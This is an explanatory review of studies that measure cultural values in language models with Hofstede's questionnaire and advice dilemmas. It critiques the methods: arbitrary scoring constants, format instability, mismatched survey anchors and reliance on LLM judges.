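The value of the constant C can change which country a model resembles. *CulFiT* (2025), a paper on training models to be more culturally aware, explains that researchers can use C to fit scores into the range from 0 to 100 or to anchor new data to Hofstede's old data. Anchoring works when the new sample includes a group comparable to one that Hofstede scored. A language model provides no such group, so researchers just pick a value. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) sets C to 0, while other studies choose whatever value puts the middle of their own results at 50.

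With C at 0, the model in the first row of the table scores 56, which is 4 points from the United States and 13 from China. With C at −15, the same answers give a score of 41, which is 19 points from the United States and 2 from China. A model that answered 3 to every question would score exactly C on every dimension, so its cultural profile would depend entirely on the values the researcher chose for C.

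The constant cancels out when we subtract one score from another that uses the same constant. So the questionnaire can show that a model's answers become 20 points more individualist when the prompt mentions the United States, but it can't show that the model's score is 4 points away from that of real Americans.

### What the questionnaire was meant for

Hofstede had a stricter rule, which the manual also states, that researchers should compare only matched samples, meaning groups of people who are alike in every measurable respect except nationality. Comparing an Italian chef with a Japanese engineer would break this rule, as *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (Masoud et al., 2023) points out.

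In a 2013 note to users of the questionnaire, Hofstede discussed two researchers who surveyed Arab students in the United Arab Emirates and were surprised that the scores differed from his. He replied that the two sets of scores weren't comparable, and that the researchers should have been surprised only if the scores had been similar. He added that new samples can't be expected to reproduce his published scores, though they usually reproduce the differences between countries.

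Hofstede's son, Gert Jan Hofstede (2018), asked readers of *VSM 2013 now also in Slovenian* to spread the message that the Values Survey Module (VSM) isn't meant for measuring individuals. Fifty runs of one model are probably more like one person filling in the form fifty times than like fifty Americans, so it is unclear whether a model can have a VSM score at all. Since a model has no age, education or occupation, no sample of people can be matched to it on these characteristics. Geert Hofstede would presumably have rejected most published distances between models and countries. He might have been more open to comparing one model's answers when it is told to respond as a Saudi and as an American, because only the nationality changes.

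The questionnaire also performs poorly with people. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, analyzed answers from 22,863 people in 57 countries to the VSM13 items for three dimensions. If the four individualism items measured one thing, their national averages would rise and fall together. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this, was only 0.04, while researchers normally want at least 0.7. For power distance it was −0.71, which means that the items tended to move in opposite directions. Across 51 countries, the resulting individualism scores had a correlation of only 0.23 with the published scores.

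Most of the respondents were students, and Hofstede had blamed badly matched samples for similarly poor results from an earlier version of the questionnaire. But when Gerlach and Eriksson restricted the sample to female students aged 18 to 28, alpha for individualism rose only to 0.13. The scores agreed somewhat better, at 0.41, with more recent country scores that other researchers had pooled from many studies.

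This makes closeness to the published scores the wrong target for research on AI. A model that imitated all 22,863 people perfectly would also have a correlation of 0.23 with the published individualism scores, and a researcher using the standard method would conclude that it represented culture badly.

### The first studies

The early studies used models that are long out of date. In 2023, Yong Cao and colleagues gave the questionnaire to ChatGPT and found that its answers most resembled American ones. Arnav Arora and colleagues turned the questions into fill-in-the-blank sentences in 13 languages for an older kind of model. The answers differed between languages, but the differences did not match those between the people who speak them.

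Masoud and colleagues avoided the problem of the constant by checking only whether a model ranked countries correctly on each dimension. They found that GPT-4's answers fitted Chinese values better than American or Arab ones. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) compared the effects of shuffling the answer options, changing the language and changing the model. The answers were fairly consistent within one language and differed more between English and Chinese.

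### Eight models and six countries

James Luther and Donald Brown, data scientists at the University of Virginia, ran two larger studies in 2025. One of them, *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested GPT-4, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, Claude Opus 4, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large. Luther and Brown left out Google's Gemini because it gave too many irrelevant replies. Each model answered the 24 questions 50 times with no country in the prompt, and 50 times with each of six country labels: China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, to its maximum so that the answers would vary as people's do.

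Luther and Brown measured how far a model was from a country by adding up the gaps on all six dimensions. They called a total of up to 90 points (an average of 15 per dimension) a strong alignment, and one of 90 to 120 points (an average of 15 to 20) a soft alignment. Without a label, five of the eight models were closest to the United States: DeepSeek-V3.1 (52), GPT-5 (87), DeepSeek-V3 (97), GPT-4.1 (108) and Claude Opus 4 (114). Llama 3.1 (68) and GPT-4 (89) were closest to Iran, and Mistral Large wasn't close to any of the six countries.

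The two DeepSeek models come from a Chinese company, yet their answers were the furthest from China's scores, at an average distance of more than 40 points per dimension. Luther and Brown conclude that a model's answers follow its training data, not its country of origin. The claim about training data is a guess, since they didn't examine any, but the results do count against the idea that Chinese developers produce models with Chinese values.

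The country labels brought seven of the eight models closer to the intended countries overall. Llama 3.1 moved 27% further away. The effects also differed a lot between countries:

| Country label | Change in total distance from that country, all eight models |
| --- | --- |
| India | 22% closer |
| Japan | 19% closer |
| China | 17% closer |
| United States | 13% closer |
| Iran | 4% further away |
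| France | 14% further away |

The French result is the strangest. When the models answered as French people, all eight scored closer to the United States than to France, by 72 points on average. They may have treated "French" as generically Western. France's published scores for power distance and uncertainty avoidance are far above the American ones, and little in a stereotype of the French suggests that difference.

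The models' scores matched Hofstede's published scores best on individualism, out of the six dimensions. Masculinity was among the worst matches, because Japan's published score is very high, at 95, and the models' scores stayed low even when the prompt mentioned Japan. That 95 is one of the most famous numbers in Hofstede's table, so the models were probably not just reproducing the table.

### English or Chinese

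The other study, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025), separates the language of the prompt from the stated country. ("WEIRD" is psychologists' abbreviation for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) It gave the questionnaire to four OpenAI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5) and the same two DeepSeek models, in English and in Simplified Chinese. Each model answered 20 times in each language with no label, with an American label and with a Chinese label. The table gives the average distance per model, calculated from the totals in the paper.

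| Prompt | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English, no label | 109 | 225 |
| Chinese, no label | 145 | 191 |
| English, with that country's label | 114 | 158 |
| Chinese, with that country's label | 143 | 177 |

On average, writing the prompt in Chinese moved the answers towards China's scores, but an English prompt with a label telling the model to answer as Chinese people moved them about twice as far. The models differed widely. GPT-4.1 aligned strongly with China (89) when only the prompt language changed. Both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States than to China in every condition, even when answering in Chinese as Chinese people. GPT-4 was closer to China than to the United States even when it answered in English with no such label.

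Five of the models appear in both studies, and three have published distances from the United States for the same condition, English with no label. DeepSeek-V3 was 97 points away in one study and 69 in the other, while DeepSeek-V3.1 was 52 and 76 points away, so their order reversed. GPT-5 changed less, with distances of 87 and 77. The studies used different sample sizes and set the constants from different collections of results, and the wording may have differed too. Any of these could have changed the distances without any difference in the models' values.

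### How American is a score of 50?

Luther and Brown don't report how close a respondent with no particular leaning would come to each country, but this is easy to calculate. They chose their constants to put the middle of their results on each dimension at 50, so a respondent in the middle on all six dimensions would score 50 on each.

| Dimension | United States, current score | China, current score |
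| --- | --- | --- |
| Power distance | 40 | 80 |
| Individualism | 60 | 43 |
| Masculinity | 62 | 66 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 46 | 30 |
| Long-term orientation | 50 | 77 |
| Indulgence | 68 | 24 |
| Total distance from a respondent who scores 50 throughout | 54 | 126 |

By Luther and Brown's standard, this bland respondent would have a strong alignment with the United States and none with China. With The Culture Factor's scores from before the 2023 revision, its distance is 109 from the United States and 159 from China, so it would still have a soft alignment with the United States.

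The six models' unlabelled English answers were also 109 points from the United States on average. So whichever set of scores we use, they were no closer to America than a respondent with no leaning. They were 225 points from China, much further than that respondent. This is decent evidence that the models' answers are unlike China's scores, and much weaker evidence that they are American. The Iranian result may have a similar explanation, since Iran's older scores are within ten points of 50 on five of the six dimensions.

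Models tend to give middling answers. In Luther and Brown's eight-model study, the average answer to 10 of the 24 questions varied by about one point or less across all 56 combinations of model and label. The country nearest to a model like this will tend to be whichever one has the most middling scores.

### Ten models in eleven languages

The broadest of these studies, *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025), found the same tendency. It tested ten models on 63 items from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey (WVS), in English and ten other languages, with translations corrected by native speakers. Each item had four versions, some with an instruction to answer from a particular cultural perspective and some without. The study collected 332,640 answers, 12 for each combination of model, language, item and version.

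All ten models gave similar answers, wherever they came from. The answers were fairly neutral on most topics and clearly progressive on a few, such as social tolerance. They were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, and neither the prompt's language nor the culture it named overcame this. Individualism does not easily explain the pattern if one uses the older scores, in which Japan is far more collectivist than the other three countries.

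Both the language and the stated culture changed the answers, but stating the culture brought them closer to the answers of people from that culture. Stating the culture in the local language worked no better than stating it in English. Luther and Brown's results for China agree with this, and there adding the local language made the match slightly worse.

In these studies, an English label was enough to bring out the difference, as we would expect if models mostly draw on what people have written about a country. But the label was an instruction to play a part, and a model that can imitate a Japanese respondent on request won't necessarily treat a Japanese user differently.

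Apparent language effects could also come from translation. *VSM 2013*, the official download page, offers volunteer-contributed versions in more than twenty languages and warns that they are posted "without quality control". If a translator chose a slightly stronger word for "security", every model would appear more collectivist in that language. The native speakers in Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's study reduce this risk but can't guarantee that "very important" is equally strong in all eleven languages.

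### Reversing the answer options

All these studies assume that a model has values and that the questionnaire reveals them. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this assumption on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They asked whether the answers stay stable when the format changes in trivial ways, whether a model's position on a few dimensions predicts its position on the others, and whether prompts can make a model answer like people from a given country.

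To test the effect of format, they used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of WVS and Pew Research questions with answers from people in 15 countries. Without changing the meaning of the questions, they reversed the order of the options, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important", and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the words of the option.

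To judge the size of the effects, they put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation between countries was 0.114, about a third of the step from one option to the next, so the countries are quite close together on average. All five models changed many of their answers when the format changed, such as when the options were reversed, and the shifts were often larger than that standard deviation.

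These were not Hofstede's questions, and the result may not carry over to his individualism score. If reversing the options makes a model rate everything as half a point less important, its answers change a lot but its individualism score stays at 56, as in the last row of the worked example. The score can change if the shift differs between items, which is likely when a model already rates interesting work as 1 and can't go lower. Khan and colleagues didn't run this test on the VSM13 items, so we don't know how much of the instability would remain.

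They did test the dimensions in another way, with a simulated hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote 100 cover letters for each dimension in two opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models then said which versions they preferred. The researchers varied whether a model compared two letters or rated each separately, whether it had to give its reasoning, how many points the rating scale had, and whether it was acting as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. For individualism, some of these changes shifted the preferences significantly and others didn't. So a paper that reports a preference for individualist letters could be right for one format and wrong for the next, though the instability isn't total. (The task also depends on GPT-4o's idea of how a collectivist writes.)

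Researchers used Hofstede's questionnaire itself to test whether some dimensions predict the rest. They used the scores of 65 countries and the models' own answers, with every constant set to zero. When they grouped countries and models using only a few dimensions, the groups often matched those based on all the dimensions little better than random groups would, and they depended heavily on which dimensions were used. This is less damaging to Hofstede's framework than it sounds, because he defined the dimensions separately on the grounds that they vary separately, and even among people they are only partly related. But it does count against the common shortcut of finding that a model is individualist and concluding that it is Western in general.

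In the last test, which used the GlobalOpinionQA questions again, Khan and colleagues prompted models to answer as people from particular countries and used software to search for the prompts that worked best. The answers were erratic and stayed far from those of real people, with distance ratios of 6.14 and 1.94 in the comparisons they report. This doesn't contradict Luther and Brown's finding that labels mostly helped, because a label can bring a model 20% closer to a country's answers and still leave it far from them.

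Khan and colleagues also revisited an experiment in which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. The choices seemed to show that models value lives in some countries more than in others. When Khan and colleagues let a model say it was indifferent, the main findings no longer held. Hofstede's questionnaire has a middle option but no way to decline a question.

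### Replies to the criticism

Asking each question many times, as Luther and Brown did, deals with chance variation in the answers but not with the effects of format, because a model that is biased toward the first option will have that bias in all 50 runs. Khan and colleagues had already removed most of the chance variation by setting the temperature to zero and averaging three runs, and the format effects remained.

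Averaging over formats is a better answer. If a model rates personal time as 2 with the options in the usual order and 3 when they are reversed, a researcher who uses both orders gets 2.5, which is at least stable. If 2.5 is right, any study that used only one order, as most published studies did, was off by half a point on that item, or 17.5 points of individualism.

Larger models may also answer more consistently. Jared Moore and colleagues found in 2024 that the larger models they tested answered questions about values fairly consistently across paraphrases and translations, though less so on controversial topics. Questions about an ideal job are hardly controversial, so the VSM13 items might get more consistent answers than the opinion questions that Khan and colleagues used.

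Other researchers blame the multiple-choice format. Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that models forced to pick an option can give different answers from the ones they give freely. Noam Benkler and colleagues let a model answer six WVS questions in its own words and had a second model score the replies. This removes the problem of option order, but the result depends on the second model's judgment. Open-ended answering is also closer to ordinary use, since people are more likely to ask a chatbot whether they should take the safer job than to ask it to rate job security from 1 to 5. Some researchers have moved to advice tasks for this reason.

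### A test on a 2026 model

*Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026), the newest and best-designed of the questionnaire studies, tested JEV, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. JEV takes a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option, but never writes text. If it gives 60% to "of utmost importance" (scored 1) and 40% to "very important" (scored 2), its expected answer is 1.4.

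They described 12 Saudi and 12 American respondents, matched in age and gender, and asked JEV to answer the 24 questions as each of them, in English and in Arabic. They also asked JEV the questions without describing a respondent. To test for format effects, they repeated everything in eight versions, one of which reversed the order of the options, and collected 288,000 answers in total. They compared JEV's profiles only with one another, so the constants cancelled out, and used Hofstede's published scores only as a benchmark for the difference between the two countries. This design follows Hofstede's rule on matched samples about as closely as a study of a model can.

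In English, JEV's Saudi respondents scored 73.6 points lower on individualism than its American respondents, compared with 66 points lower in Hofstede's scores. In Arabic, the gap was 54.1 points. The other gaps were in the same direction as Hofstede's except for long-term orientation, where JEV's Saudi score was 33 points below the American one and Hofstede's is 10 points above it. The gaps in power distance and uncertainty avoidance were too small, and the gap in indulgence was nearly three times too large.

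Asseri and Asseri combined the six dimensions by treating the difference between the countries as a direction with a length. JEV's English answers covered 87% of the published difference in the right direction, but they also deviated in other directions and missed the target by 62% of that difference. In the same way, someone who sets out to walk 100 metres north but ends up 87 metres north and 61 metres to one side is about 62 metres from the destination. JEV's Arabic answers covered 62% of the difference and missed by 60%.

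The national difference kept its direction in all eight versions of the request. This result and that of Khan and colleagues, who tested other models on other questions, could both be true. If reversing the options shifts the Saudi and American answers equally, the shift cancels out when we subtract one from the other. A single profile can then be unreliable while the difference between two profiles is fairly reliable. We don't yet know whether this also holds for current chatbots, which do write text.

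With no respondent described, JEV's answers were closer to those it gave for Americans than to those it gave for Saudis in 15 of the 16 combinations of language and version. But in English they were still about 61 points from its American answers, and almost none of that distance was in the direction of its Saudi answers. JEV's default answers mostly differ from both sets in ways unrelated to the contrast between the two countries, so "American by default" would be a poor summary.

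The gap between the Saudi and American respondents was smaller mainly when the questions were in Arabic, and the language of the respondent's description made little difference. For example, in English the Saudi respondents agreed more strongly than the Americans that employees should never break a company's rules, but in Arabic the two gave the same answer. JEV was trained mostly on English text and was less confident in Arabic, at least in the version of the request that TypeSafe recommends. The smaller gap may therefore reflect a weaker ability to tell the two nationalities apart in Arabic rather than a cultural difference.

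JEV's error on long-term orientation suggests that it relied on a general picture of Saudis as proud people who are loyal to their friends, rather than on memorised Hofstede scores. Two of the items concern doing a service to a friend and pride in one's country, and the formula counts both as short-term. JEV made its Saudis prouder and more helpful than its Americans, which gave them a low score. If it had memorised Hofstede's scores, it would have got the direction right. The stereotype of proud, loyal Saudis also produces a large gap in individualism. Age shifted the answers about as much as nationality did, also in stereotyped ways.

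A picture like this can match Hofstede's scores even if the scores explain nothing about the model. The benchmark gap of 66 points also relies on the older American individualism score of 91, which has since been revised to 60. JEV reproduced that gap even though it cannot write sentences, so a model can have a strongly "collectivist" Saudi profile on this questionnaire without having any manner of speaking.

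## Advice and judgement tasks: how much weight models give to the self and the group

Researchers have started testing models on dilemmas where advice has to weigh a person's own wishes against their family's, such as whether to give up a degree that their parents chose and paid for. They do this partly because such dilemmas are closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire is. Jeripity Venkata adds that a model may recognize a values questionnaire and tailor its answers to it, yet give quite different advice to someone with a problem.

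### From a reply to a score

In *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 dilemmas about individualism, each with one individualist and one collectivist option. In one dilemma, a medicine would help protect the user's vulnerable family from infection but gives the user constant nausea and migraines. Taking it counts as collectivist and refusing it as individualist. The researchers instruct the model to pick a side, which makes scoring easy because the score is the percentage of individualist choices.

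Jeripity Venkata let the models answer at length and used two LLM judges (language models that score another model's text), Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, to rate the answers. The judges scored every answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

Forced choices and judge ratings treat relational framing differently. Suppose a woman's husband wants her to give up her career. One model replies, "Keep your job. It's your life and your decision." Another replies, "Keep your job, and talk it over with your husband and both families, so that they can see what the household gains from it." A forced choice gives both models the same score, because both recommend keeping the job. A judge would probably rate the second reply as more collectivist, because it treats the job as a matter for the whole family. So a model can recommend the individualist option every time and still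 frame its advice relationally.

### 840 answers

Jeripity Venkata's audit, from April 2026, tested free advice from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten dilemmas. The users in them want to:

- leave a degree their parents chose
- keep a career after marriage
- object to a manager's decision
- turn down a match their family arranged
- leave an unhappy marriage
- take a job abroad although they are the eldest child of ageing parents
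- see a therapist against their family's wishes
- miss a religious event for work
- question a doctor's treatment
- report a relative to the authorities

For each of nine countries, each model answered every dilemma in the local language, in the local language with a country label, and in English with the label, giving 810 answers. The other 30 answers, to the dilemmas in English with no country label, serve as the results for the United States.

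Jeripity Venkata then compared each rating with an "anchor", the average answer in the user's country to a World Values Survey question meant to cover a related topic, converted to a scale from 1 to 5. The gap is the rating minus the anchor, so a positive gap is supposed to mean that the advice was more individualist than local opinion. The average gap was +0.76, and it was larger for GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude (+0.89) than for Gemini (+0.46).

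The table splits each country's gap into its two parts. The averages come from the paper's detailed results and reproduce its published gaps to within about 0.02.

| Country | Average anchor | Average rating of the advice | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nigeria | 2.05 | 3.91 | +1.85 |
| Russia | 2.76 | 3.96 | +1.19 |
| China | 2.50 | 3.65 | +1.15 |
| Brazil | 3.24 | 4.13 | +0.89 |
| India | 2.22 | 3.04 | +0.82 |
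| Germany | 3.51 | 4.22 | +0.70 |
| United States | 3.58 | 4.23 | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.34 | 3.87 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 3.52 | 3.69 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 4.11 | 3.68 | −0.43 |

Jeripity Venkata highlights Nigeria and India as having the largest gaps, but India's is only the fifth largest. The models also adapted most to India, with an average rating close to the "balanced" midpoint of 3. The ratings for the other nine countries lie between 3.65 and 4.23, while their anchors range from 2.05 to 4.11. The gaps therefore differ mostly because of the anchors rather than the advice.

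### What the anchors measure

The anchors use five questions, which Jeripity Venkata labels authority, gender, divorce, obedience and religion. Only the religion label matches the World Values Survey questionnaire from those years.

| Label in the audit | Dilemmas that use it | What the survey question is about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority (Q71) | Degree, manager, doctor | Confidence in the government |
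| Gender (Q75) | Career after marriage | Confidence in universities |
| Divorce (Q45) | Arranged match, unhappy marriage | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad |
| Obedience (Q31) | Job abroad, reporting a relative | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| Religion (Q6) | Therapist, religious event | How important religion is in one's life |

The anchors suggest that Jeripity Venkata used the wrong data, rather than just listing the wrong question numbers. Germany's anchor for "divorce" is 2.35 and India's is 2.39, which would be very odd if the question were about accepting divorce. Japan's is 5.00, the highest possible. That fits the question on authority, since 81% of Japanese respondents called greater respect for authority a bad thing, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), a data catalogue. Jeripity Venkata had GPT-4o independently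 match the dilemmas to the five topics, and it mostly chose the same ones, but this checks only the labels.

The conversion to a five-point scale is also doubtful. Jeripity Venkata writes that an anchor of 5.00 means a country's average is at the top of the question's own scale, which would require every Japanese respondent to give the same answer, but their answers convert to about 4.6. The American answers on confidence in the government, from IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), convert to about 3.6, while the audit lists 4.10. The published anchors look more like positions relative to other countries, with 5 for the highest national average and 1 for the lowest.

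If so, Japan's 5 means that Japan ranked first among countries, whereas a judge's 5 means that a text was strongly individualist, so subtracting one from the other gives a number with no clear meaning. Better survey questions would solve only part of this problem. Even if we knew exactly how many Indians accept divorce, we wouldn't know how the judges would rate an Indian aunt's advice to an unhappily married niece. To find out, researchers would have to collect advice on the same ten dilemmas from people in each country and have the same judges rate it.

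So the +0.76 doesn't show that the models' advice is too individualist for anyone. Two judges found the advice fairly individualist, with an average rating of 3.8, but some of that may come from the dilemmas themselves. In one, a user who wants to see a therapist has had severe anxiety for almost a year, has a doctor's recommendation and says, "I genuinely need help." A careful adviser in a very collectivist family might also recommend going.

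### The judges

Both judges were models, and no people rated the answers. The two judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.575, so they shared only about a third of their variation. This matters less for an average over 90 answers than for a single answer, because the judges' random errors largely cancel out. Errors that both judges make don't cancel out, and two models trained on similar text may well misjudge individualist advice in the same way.

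The judges also knew which country each user came from, so they might have rated the same advice differently for a Nigerian and an American. The audit accidentally tested this. Its local language for Nigeria was English, so the unlabelled "Nigerian" prompts were word for word the same as the American ones. The answers were rated 4.17 on average when the judges believed the user was Nigerian and 4.23 when they believed the user was American. Knowing the country seems to have made little difference to the ratings, at least in this case.

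The same overlap inflates the gap for Nigeria. The 30 answers to unlabelled prompts count as advice to Nigerians, although nothing in those prompts indicated that they came from Nigerians. Leaving these answers out reduces Nigeria's gap from 1.85 to about 1.72.

One of the judges, DeepSeek-V3, also gave separate ratings for autonomy and for family orientation, which is the closest the audit comes to measuring relational framing. Autonomy averaged about 4.6 and family orientation 2.8. The models nearly always presented the decision as the user's own, but they did not leave the family out. (Llama rated nearly everything close to 3 on these extra scales, so Jeripity Venkata didn't use its ratings.)

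### Advice for 36 countries

A researcher can use a correlation, without subtracting anything, to test whether a model's advice is more individualist for more individualist countries. Kharchenko and colleagues correlated Hofstede's current individualism scores for 36 countries with the percentage of individualist choices for each country. They either told the model to imagine being "proudly and thoroughly" from the country or translated the dilemma into the country's main language. Their paper appeared in 2025, but its models date from 2023 and 2024.

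| Model | Told to answer as someone from the country | Asked in the country's language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Command R+ | 0.46 | −0.13 |
| Gemma | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

With 36 countries, a correlation has to be at least about 0.33 to be statistically significant, and five of the ten reach that level. The paper marks correlations as small as 0.03 as significant, so its tests must have used more data points than the 36 countries. Even a correlation of 0.46 means that the country scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in advice. Changing the language had the predicted effect only in the two OpenAI models. This may reflect ability more than culture, since the other models may have handled machine-translated dilemmas poorly in languages for which they had little training text.

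Individualism fitted better than Hofstede's other dimensions, as it did in Luther and Brown's questionnaire study. For power distance, eight of the ten correlations were negative, whereas a model that had simply memorised Hofstede's tables should have done better.

Telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country can also lead to caricature. Kharchenko and colleagues told Llama 3 to answer as an Italian and asked whether children fighting over toys should compete or negotiate. Its answer began with "Amico mio!" and included the claim that family harmony reigns supreme in Italian culture. An answer like this shows that the model can produce a national stereotype, but not how it would respond to an Italian parent who asked for help.

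### Japan

Advice to Japanese users had an average rating of 3.68, almost the same as advice to Chinese (3.65) and Mexican (3.69) users. Japan's gap is negative (−0.43) only because its anchor is so high, yet Jeripity Venkata's suspicion that models rely on old stereotypes of Japan rests on that gap.

The questions on respect for authority and religion produce that anchor. Japan scores 5.00 on both, but it averages 3.46 on the other three questions, where the United States averages 4.07. Neither of the first two measures individualism. Hofstede would have put respect for authority under power distance, and someone with no religion can be devoted to their family. Jeripity Venkata checked whether the marriage and gender dilemmas had caused the reversal, and found that the gap grew to −0.48 without them. That check removed the question on respect for authority from the comparison, but not the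 one on religion.

The stereotype explanation has better support in results that don't use the anchors. In English, the advice had an average rating of 4.23 with no country label and 3.50 with "I am from Japan". The same dilemmas in Japanese, with no label, averaged 3.90. Stating the user's nationality in English therefore lowered the rating more than twice as much as switching to Japanese did. Each average comes from only 30 answers, though, and the pattern was different for Hindi, where the language alone lowered the rating to 3.15, nearly as low as the label did in English (3.05).

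Kharchenko and colleagues found something similar with a different benchmark. The models mostly made collectivist choices for Japan and individualist ones for America, although the two countries' current individualism scores are almost equal. If the researchers had used the older scores, the same choices would have counted as culturally accurate. We therefore can't tell from a good fit with the older scores whether a model has learned anything from Japanese people or only from textbooks about them.

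### Marriage and the workplace

The models' advice also varied by topic. Jeripity Venkata found the largest gaps for keeping a career after marriage (+1.85), turning down an arranged match (+1.78) and leaving an unhappy marriage (+1.44). The only clearly negative gap was for objecting to a manager (−0.26). Jeripity Venkata concludes from this that models are individualist about private life but defer to authority at work.

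The anchor for the manager dilemma is confidence in the government, so the negative gap doesn't measure deference. Adding the anchors back to the gaps gives the judges' average ratings, which are about 4.3 for the career after marriage, 4.2 for the arranged match, 3.9 for the unhappy marriage, 3.2 for the religious event and 3.1 for the manager. The manager dilemma is still different, but less so than the gaps suggest, and the advice on it was balanced rather than collectivist.

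Jeripity Venkata suspects that models learned their caution from HR guides and management forums, but the dilemma itself may be enough to explain it. The user says that objecting openly to a senior colleague can seriously damage their career, so advice to speak privately with the manager serves the user's own interests. An ambitious individualist might do the same. Whatever the cause, a single score for each country can't capture the difference between marriage and work, which is about as large as the difference between the United States and India.

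### Language or country label

When the country label stayed the same, using the local language lowered Claude's ratings by 0.14 points and raised Gemini's by 0.14. It also raised GPT-5.4's by 0.09, but that change was not statistically significant.

These effects are small, and the evidence for them is not strong. The p-values, which measure how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, were 0.017 for Claude and 0.034 for Gemini. Jeripity Venkata used a stricter significance threshold when testing the three models' overall gaps. Under the same threshold here, Claude's result would be borderline and Gemini's would not be significant. The audit goes too far in calling GPT-5.4 "language-agnostic", because GPT-5.4's shift was not much smaller than Gemini's.

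If the opposite effects in Claude and Gemini are real, they are a problem for any explanation based on national culture, because the countries and languages were the same for both models. The difference must come from something about how the companies built the models.

The label had a somewhat larger effect. Adding it to a prompt in the local language lowered the average rating by 0.20. The drop was largest for Mexico (0.53), which makes sense because a Spanish prompt could come from many countries. But it was nearly as large for China (0.45), where the language already strongly suggested the country. The rating rose by 0.17 for Brazil. Jeripity Venkata also considered whether polite forms in languages such as Hindi make advice sound more deferential than it is. Polite forms can't explain the whole shift, since the label had a similar effect in English.

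A study of mental health advice found that language mattered more than nationality, so ranking language lower would be premature. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses to culturally anchored mental health attitudes* varied both the language of a message about a friend and whether the people in it lived in China or the United States. ChatGPT-4o rated its likelihood of recommending a therapist at 81.2 in English and 72.3 in Chinese. Where the people lived made no significant difference to this rating. The lower rating in Chinese isn't necessarily a sign of collectivism, because Chinese text may simply mention therapists less often as a source of help.

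### The same tasks in English and Chinese

In "Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI" (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang made a broader case that the language of a prompt affects a model's answers. They tested a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. They ran each task 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese, according to Dolan (2026) in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*. Both models' answers changed in the direction cultural psychology predicts.

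| Task | Difference when the prompt was in Chinese | Where the idea comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating statements about loyalty to a group | More agreement | Collectivism scales, some of them related to Hofstede |
| Choosing two circles to represent a person and, for example, a colleague | More overlap | Research on close relationships and on interdependent self-construal |
| Explaining why someone behaved in a certain way | More weight on the situation, less on personality | Research on holistic and analytic thinking |
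| Judging arguments that are valid but have absurd conclusions | More rejections | Research on holistic and analytic thinking |
| Predicting whether a situation will change | More change expected | Research on holistic and analytic thinking |

Only the first task has a direct connection to Hofstede. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* quotes one of its statements, "Individuals should stick with the group even through difficulties," which comes from a questionnaire by Boonghee Yoo and colleagues. They designed it to measure Hofstede's dimensions in individuals, which his own questionnaire can't do. The circles fit Markus and Kitayama's work on how people see themselves. The last three tasks belong to a separate line of research, associated with the psychologist Richard Nisbett, on whether people focus on an object or its surroundings. A model could predict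 more change in Chinese without giving more weight to the group.

None of these tasks tests Hall's theory either. Lu and colleagues also found more "context-sensitive" answers in Chinese, but they meant answers along the lines of "it depends on the situation". Stating this openly and then listing the situations is low-context communication in Hall's sense.

Lu and Zhang told Dolan that the effects were "medium to large by behavioral science standards". Those standards divide a difference by how much people vary, and 100 runs of one model usually vary much less than 100 people do. In the mental health study, for example, ChatGPT-4o rated the depression in the vignettes at 68.2 in English and 66.7 in Chinese. The difference is only 1.5 points, but it amounts to about 0.4 standard deviations because the ratings hardly varied between runs. In a study of people, researchers would call this a small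 to medium effect. Effect sizes of this kind measure how consistent a change is, and are a much weaker guide to whether a user would notice it.

In a more practical test, Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to help an insurance company choose between two slogans, one about "your peace of mind" and the other about "your family's future". GPT-4 leaned towards the individual slogan when prompted in English and the family slogan when prompted in Chinese. It showed the same pattern for other products, such as toothbrushes.

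The emphasis on family in GPT-4's Chinese answers may reflect an assumption about the customers rather than a greater value placed on family. A consultant asked the question in Chinese would reasonably assume that the customers are Chinese and recommend what is likely to sell. Lu and colleagues also told the models in English to answer as an average person born and living in China, and the answers became more like those from Chinese prompts. The prompt's language may therefore affect the answers largely by indicating the country. Repeating the slogan task in both languages, with the customers specified as being in Toronto, would help show whether language has any further effect.

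### A replication with newer models

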